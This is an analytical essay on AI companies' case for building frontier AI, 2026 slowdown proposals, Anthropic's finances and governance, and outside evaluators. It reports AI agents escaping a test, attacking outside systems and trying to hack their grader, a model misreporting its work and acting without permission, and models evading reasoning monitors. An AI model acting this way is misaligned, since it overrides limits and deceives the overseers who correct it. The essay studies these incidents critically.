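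People disagree about whether Anthropic is racing to build AI. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is racing and leads others to race. Amodei denies that its strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field and that the company has handled this tension imperfectly.

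Only the professor's own habits stop her from writing the review, while a company also has competitors that may take advantage if it is careful. This makes the company's failure easier to excuse, but also more likely.

A company that doubts its future restraint should do something now to make restraint more likely, such as giving someone else the power to stop it, rather than simply predict failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads moral philosophy tonight. Possibilists would let him play video games instead, because he could still give the money tomorrow, while actualists would tell him to read, because otherwise he won't give it.

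### Was 2023 too early to pause?

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But current models provide endless evidence about how AI goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

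If only one six-month pause is possible, laboratory researchers would probably learn more from a pause in 2026 than from one in 2023, because the 2026 models show the behaviour they need to study and the weaker 2023 models did not.

But research isn't the only use for extra time. Amodei's own plan depends on outside evaluators, new laws and cooperation with China, and he writes that slowing down would give society more time for public deliberation. Six months is a short time to write a law, and governments might have wasted it, but they could have started on all of these in 2023 without a dangerous model to examine.

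Amodei also has an interest in this verdict. A pause would have stopped his company along with the others, and if the pause was a good idea, he was wrong not to support it. That is a reason to check his argument carefully. The part about research holds up better than the part about time in general.

His verdict on the 2023 letter doesn't settle what to do now, even if it is correct. Someone could think the letter was premature and still want a complete stop in 2026, because the models have become more dangerous. Another person could agree with the letter but think a pause is less useful now, because more companies would have to join it.

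### Whether to stop or go on

A project that should never have started can still be worth finishing, though many people believe it should stop. Suppose a project has two stages. The first does 10 units of harm and no good, and the second does 7 units of good and 2 of harm. The whole project is a net loss of 5, so nobody should start it. But once the first stage is over, its harm has already happened, and finishing brings a net good of 5.

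The opposite mistake is to think a project should continue because it already exists. Suppose the first stage does 10 units of good and 1 of harm, and the second does 3 of good and 8 of harm. The whole project does 4 more units of good than harm, so starting it was better than doing nothing. But after the first stage, the only remaining choice is whether to run the second, which would do 5 more units of harm than good.

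In 1945, Franck and colleagues anticipated the argument that the government had to use the atomic bomb because taxpayers had spent so much on it. Using the bomb would not have recovered the money. They replied that the public would understand that a country can prepare a weapon solely for an extreme emergency, and that the factories could be useful in peacetime.

For AI, "stop" could mean several things. A company could switch off the models it already sells, or keep selling them but train no stronger ones, and it could do either alone or with its rivals. The existence of current models is a good reason to study them and defend against their misuse, but training the next one is a separate decision with its own risks. A person who wishes nobody had founded these companies could still want their safety researchers to carry on, because people would still know how to build AI if those researchers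 were dismissed.

Who is choosing also matters. *We're not ready* says that the world would pause immediately if it were up to its author, but that it isn't, and that he is less sure whether a partial pause would be good. He can fairly judge the two separately because a pause by everyone and a pause by some are different options, but he would be evading the question if he used the impossibility of a full pause as a reason not to examine a partial one.

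Some of Amodei's critics focus on the next choice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow the car, but Häggström says the driver needs to stop. This argument doesn't depend on whether the journey was a mistake. The analogy is weak because it includes only one car, while Amodei thinks an authoritarian state would continue developing AI.

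In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) takes that possibility into account. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. He has set out in advance what would change his mind, which Wilson had not done in 1945.

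The past still matters to the next choice for two reasons. A company that has broken its promises before will probably do so again. And if governments always let a project continue because the worst harm has already happened, companies will learn to start first and ask permission afterwards. To discourage this, a government might stop a project that would now do slightly more good than harm, or let it finish but deny its owners the profit.

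## How AI companies justify building what they call dangerous

The heads of the leading AI companies accept much of what their critics say about the danger, but build the technology anyway. Their published reasons form an argument with five premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

### What the leaders say could happen

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to a September 2026 article carried by NDTV. The article also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10% to 25%. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to wield it. By September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm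 of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's range isn't directly comparable with Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the death of all humans within a decade, because "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes. The risk Amodei describes is still very large. If the only choice were between AI and no AI, a 25% risk would be justified under the break-even formula only if the benefit of success were at least a third as large as the harm from disaster.

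Anthropic used more guarded language in the prospectus for its public share sale, published on 26 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if people fail to develop and deploy advanced AI responsibly. That condition makes the danger sound like a result of other people's carelessness. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company yet knew how to make such systems safe enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer.

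### The argument in five premises

The companies make their case in essays, filings and speeches. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. The benefits are very large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.
2. Someone will build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".
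3. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the risk. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that OpenAI sought much more computing power because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI".
4. This company is that developer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". Pachocki promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.
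5. Commercial pressure will not change that. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," Amodei said on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The companies conclude that they do more good by building advanced AI than they would by stopping. The first three premises are about the world, and people outside the companies can investigate them. In the last two, a company vouches for its own character, and its interests are most likely to distort its judgement there.

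### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from his company. It calls for limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe.

Amodei's first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but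 Amodei thinks more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
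3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

For the third step, Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later add a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to The Indian Express. But he doesn't want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese companies are free to continue. He would also keep advanced chips from China, because he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to the blogger Alberto. A country will be reluctant to negotiate with someone who first wants it to fall further behind.

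Amodei also has a personal stake in medical progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. This is an interest in the sense used here, though very different from owning shares, because millions of patients have it too and none of them would be worse off if he acted on it honestly. It could still affect his judgement, because someone who has seen the harm a few years' delay can do may find that harm easier to imagine than a disaster that has never happened.

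### Pachocki, Altman and Musk

Pachocki published his essay six days before Amodei's. He worries most about whether an AI will keep human values in situations unlike those in its training. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise to such situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

OpenAI relies heavily on checking what its models do, partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki reports that reading their reasoning is becoming less reliable, because the models are getting better at manipulating it and can do more without writing any of it down. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

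OpenAI's chief scientist also explains that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he isn't calling a great acceleration the right collective choice. He can consistently help speed up work that he doubts the industry as a whole should speed up, since a company can gain by racing even when all companies would be better off if none did. But a company in that position has a strong reason to accept binding limits when somebody offers them.

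Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to let in independent evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added the next day that companies don't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before they begin. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote only "Dario is right."

Neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argues that Musk gave up nothing with his three words. He notes that President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" two days later, and that neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended it by the time he wrote, on 17 September. Musk may have had a commercial reason to be friendly, because Anthropic rents a lot of data centre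 capacity from him, according to the International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. But a real slowdown might reduce Anthropic's spending with him, so this doesn't fully explain his support.

### If AI is coming anyway, so are its benefits

People who doubt the first premise can point out that the great benefits are still forecasts. The Los Angeles Times quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo as saying that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside the technology industry. But profits so far are a poor guide to future medical benefits. A treatment still in the laboratory earns nothing and may later save many lives, and even a modest chance of curing most diseases would be worth a lot.

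A more serious difficulty is that the second premise greatly weakens the first. If someone else will build advanced AI anyway, someone else will also deliver most of the cures. Suppose the cures arrive in 2034 with Anthropic's help and in 2035 without it. Anthropic can then take credit only for making them arrive a year sooner. That would still save many lives, but the dangers would also arrive a year sooner. Amodei now wants the industry to give up a year or two of speed for safety, which would mean sacrificing the main benefit his company can claim for itself.

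The companies could reply that authoritarian governments would share the benefits less fairly, or would use AI to oppress people. That is a substantial reason to care who builds AI, and it may be the best defence of the first two premises together. This reason applies much less to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American.

In January, Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yet his September plan assumes that companies and governments can agree to limit what they build. If they can, the speed of AI development is a choice, and the second premise, that AI is inevitable, is true only until they reach such an agreement.

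To justify what the companies do now, the premise must also be that a less careful developer is likely to build advanced AI nearly as soon, not just that somebody will eventually. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, the two could slow down somewhat without being overtaken. Defenders answer that a rival might secretly break an agreement to slow down, which is a good reason to want inspections but a weaker reason to refuse any slowdown.

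### Does a careful company make the frontier safer?

A company building frontier AI can use what it learns to reduce the risk. Pachocki says progress on safety has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. For example, researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. He also sees a need for powerful, well-behaved AI to defend computer systems against dangerous AI. He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

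A careful company can also set an example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. Altman's promise to copy Anthropic's evaluators is good evidence that it sometimes works.

In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, the columnist Parmy Olson questions whether a sudden explosion in machine intelligence would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. Being first helps only if the winner can control what it has made, and according to Pachocki, nobody can yet be confident of that. Olson also quotes Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit and expects practical bottlenecks to hold AI back for years. If he is right, both the danger and the need to get there first are less urgent.

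Companies also push one another to move faster. OpenAI pursues self-improving AI to stay at the frontier. Anthropic warned in June, in a post that Olson quotes, that slowing down could let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". If a careful company's research cut the whole industry's risk by a quarter, but the extra competition raised the remaining risk by a third, the risk would return to its original level. Nobody has measured either effect, so the third premise could be true of one company but not another, or in 2021 but not in 2026.

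Olson's most damaging criticism is that under Anthropic's logic "nothing could make it stop". By that logic, the company should continue as long as a less careful rival exists, however dangerous the work becomes. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. To answer Olson, the company would need to state what evidence would convince it of this, precisely enough for outsiders to recognize that evidence if it appeared.

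### Every company is the careful one

The fourth premise, which is the easiest for a company to believe, is also the hardest for outsiders to check. According to the NDTV article, each company doubts its rivals' judgement and so would rather arrive first as the "responsible one". The companies can't all be right about this, and neither can the researchers who each think they are more careful than their peers.

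The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. The company refused to remove some safeguards for the Pentagon, which then labelled it a supply chain risk. That refusal is a good sign because it exposed Anthropic to a real loss. But Olson writes that Anthropic doesn't appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it had recently refused to let a British government agency test its latest model.

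OpenAI's record shows why outsiders should want more than a company's own account of its models' safety. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled at the start of September, "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both could be right, since a model can improve in most ways and get worse in one, but a company that evaluates its own models can choose which tests to emphasise.

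An AI company often controls the evidence of risk as well. In early September OpenAI confirmed a third case in which its agents hacked an outside website, but only after Reuters reported it, according to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*. The company has since acknowledged that it needs to change how and when it reports such cases.

Pachocki's warning that nobody has solved alignment is more credible than either company's claim to be careful, because the warning makes his employer's product harder to defend.

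### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator show how much money depends on its judgement. The 2025 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Net loss |
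|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of $8 billion | $42 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $974 million | $66.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million | $23.29 billion |

Anthropic's net losses are misleading because they come mostly from a cost on paper. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and the cost of those notes rose with the company's value. This accounted for $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The operating figures are a better guide to the business, which was close to breaking even.

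The spending commitments matter more for the fifth premise. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. A full year of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $67.8 billion, which would not quite cover that year's commitments.

Anthropic held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its share sale raised about $79 billion more. It could therefore afford a pause of several months. But it expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, more than twice those sums combined, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

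Pausing alone would also put existing revenue at risk. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. They might leave if a rival released a better model. If every company slowed down, customers would have no better model to switch to. A purely selfish company in Anthropic's position could therefore favour a joint slowdown and oppose pausing alone, which is roughly Amodei's view. An unselfish company that feared reckless rivals might favour the same policy, so one can't infer a company's motive from this policy alone.

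The founders' personal wealth is also at stake. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that the company's seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares were worth almost $2 billion.

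Amodei argued that the money strengthens the company's resolve to do the right thing, and this argument has some merit. A company with plenty of money can refuse a bad contract more easily than one about to run out. The new shareholders also can't simply vote the founders out, because the founders together control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains.

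That arrangement protects the founders from investors, but not from their own interests or the contracts they have signed. Thezvi also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, something Amodei thinks companies should pursue very carefully, if at all. In January, Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz, and he was right to worry. His promise in November that business pressure would not sway the company may be sincere, but people usually overestimate how well they will resist such pressure.

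### Restraint and racing in one month

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was less truthful than its predecessor in telling users what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

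OpenAI showed real restraint in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, a natural occasion to show off a new model. But customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. The decision delayed a product but may have done little to slow the research. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI kept refining the underlying model and that this work could help shape later versions. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

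Another decision that month is better evidence of caution. On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, testing and some uses of its most powerful models until it had added precautions, according to Mint. OpenAI gave up research time and had no sales to protect, because no customer was waiting for that model. The delay in stopping the run is less reassuring, since an AI agent can do a lot in two and a half hours.

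There was plenty of evidence of racing that same month. OpenAI had paused GPT-6 Astra's training for a little over two weeks, then released the model to a limited group of users. On 3 September, OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as "critical", its term for a model that can find new weaknesses and attack secure systems without human help. Days later, in the same week as Pachocki's warning, OpenAI reported that each of its researchers was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AI agents had taken over much of the researchers' technical troubleshooting.

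Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September but, on thezvi's reading of its prospectus, will not limit the pace of the rest of its work unilaterally. It has since told investors that it is considering requiring people to review some research and development decisions, which would slow the process at least slightly. Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman did delay, and called a share sale in 2026 "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. He gave up less than it might seem, because his finance chief had recently told staff to expect a sale no earlier than 2027.

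These decisions suggest that both companies will accept delays of weeks for safety when they have seen a specific fault. Neither has yet shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its place at the frontier.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. A warning can make a company's product sound powerful, make the company look responsible to the people it wants to hire, and lead to rules that hurt competitors more than the company itself. Karpf argues that Amodei asks the government to require the kinds of testing Anthropic already does, and contrasts this with the stricter enforcement and liability that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has called for.

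If the warnings are mainly a sales technique, companies should emphasize them where they help sales and drop them where they hurt. Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because its main readers were investors. The length of its risk disclosures proves little, even though they filled 80 of the 261 pages in a draft, because companies have to disclose risks to investors and can be sued if they don't. But Thezvi found that the version published in October mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. That counts against the idea that Anthropic uses the prospect of extinction to attract investors. It also suggests that the company describes the same danger differently to different people, which is a reason to distrust its wording even if the worry is genuine.

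The timing of Amodei's warnings counts in his favour. He called for regulation of AI long before he had the power to impose his preferences on the industry, as Alberto points out, and he has repeated the warnings even when critics accused him of exaggerating. The warnings may now create legal problems too. A coalition of campaign groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Moran, and a company that has published warnings about its technology will find it hard to claim it didn't know the risks.

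Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the warnings about AI are true. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, but this demand doesn't necessarily mean they think the company is safe. thezvi notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. An investor who believed in a 10% risk of extinction could still sensibly buy the shares, because every other investment would also be worthless if that happened.

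Better evidence would come from Anthropic acting on its stated fears when doing so goes against its interests. For example, it could support a law that would hurt it more than its rivals, or hold back a model after a competitor had released an equally good one. On the day of the share sale, Amodei said the aim was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". The company has mostly been winning since he called for a slowdown, so he has not yet had to show what he would do if it were losing.

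## Outside checks on the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that outsiders should help judge their work. These outsiders could include trustees, independent directors, evaluators with desks in the companies' offices, and governments. How much they can do depends on who appoints and pays them, what they can see, whether they can stop anything, and who can remove them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

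Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets the directors put safety before profit, but does little to make them do so. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance.

The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose most of the directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. They may not hold a financial stake in the company. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would elect their own successors, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the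 trustees' consent.

Anthropic's trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could elect directors who were willing to. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. That role doesn't seem to give trustees a regular view of how Anthropic trains its models, so they probably depend on what directors and managers tell them.

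The seven co-founders keep a lot of power too. The special share that gives them a majority on ordinary matters also lets them elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. At the end of September 2026, each founder held more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but each founder's remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion.

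The trust's control of Anthropic's board has weakened another safeguard. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, so the company doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

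Friendship, loyalty and shared beliefs may still sway trustees who own no shares. The founders' judgement would matter less if the trustees were ready to replace directors who ignored a danger. The trustees have not yet had to show that they are ready, and OpenAI's experience suggests that replacing directors would be hard.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Sam Altman had helped design this arrangement, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. On 17 November the board dismissed him as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him.

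Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, and so did venture capitalists. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

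The letter doesn't prove that the employees put money before safety. Even an employee with no shares might reasonably have distrusted a board that removed a popular leader with very little explanation. Employees could have signed out of financial interest, honest judgement or both, and nobody can tell from the letter how much each contributed.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the people who knew how to build the product could leave. The board also knew less about the company than its position suggests. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

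Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. When asked if people could see it happen there, she said, "Yes, I think we could" (TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

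Hadfield's answer is more convincing. The trust has to act through the directors it elects, which makes a sudden rupture less likely but also slows the trust in an emergency. Anthropic's staff own shares in the company, as OpenAI's staff did in theirs, and Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei over safety, employees could see the effect on their savings within minutes.

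### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators inside a company should at least see more than trustees do. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced the first result of the promise in its chief executive's September essay, a team from METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley that assesses frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms:

- Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
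- They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.
- Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.
- It can require them to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what is behind it.

Anthropic keeps its models' design secret because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share design details when a risk assessment really requires them. It also encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

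Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic has written about biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR's terms may be partly the result of hard bargaining.

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. This meets the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

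It is harder to see how Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, meets the same standard. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. This gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

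METR's record gives some reason for confidence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, along with an updated version of the review that anticipated changes to the report. Readers could therefore compare METR's opinions in the two versions.

A better test came in November, when METR published findings from about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and from interviews with its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. It also compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

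METR published this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to speed up.

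Both reasons may be sincere, and the second is a safety reason. They also happen to favour the company. A third party could decide such disputes by reading the full text and ruling on each redaction, which would cost Anthropic little if its reasons are good. (McCandlish said this project was separate from the new embedded team, so it isn't yet evidence about how the October terms work.)

### Four assessors at OpenAI

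In September, Altman had also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

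Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms and describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo has also published many of its terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Selected models, tests and transcripts, for six weeks |
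| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Needs confirmation of what employees say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that it refused. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning about something that left no written trace might never reach the public.

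The ban on Transluce publicly discussing internal models is more troubling. The OpenAI model that escaped its offline environment in September was a research model that no customer had used. If Transluce found a similar fault in such a model, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delay makes sense for a security weakness that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding that managers ignored a warning. A report that appears after a model's release also can't influence the decision to release it.

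At OpenAI, METR will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

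Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the assessors there must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

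Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised. The three may be bitter about losing their jobs, but anyone can compare the promise with Transluce's published terms.

Assessors also need enough time to use their access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and a third from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine has a conflict of interest because its parent organisation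 is suing OpenAI, but here it relies on the researchers' own account.

### Karpf's objections

Dave Karpf argued against embedded evaluators in September, before either company had published its terms. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks that without that threat, the industry will capture its monitors.

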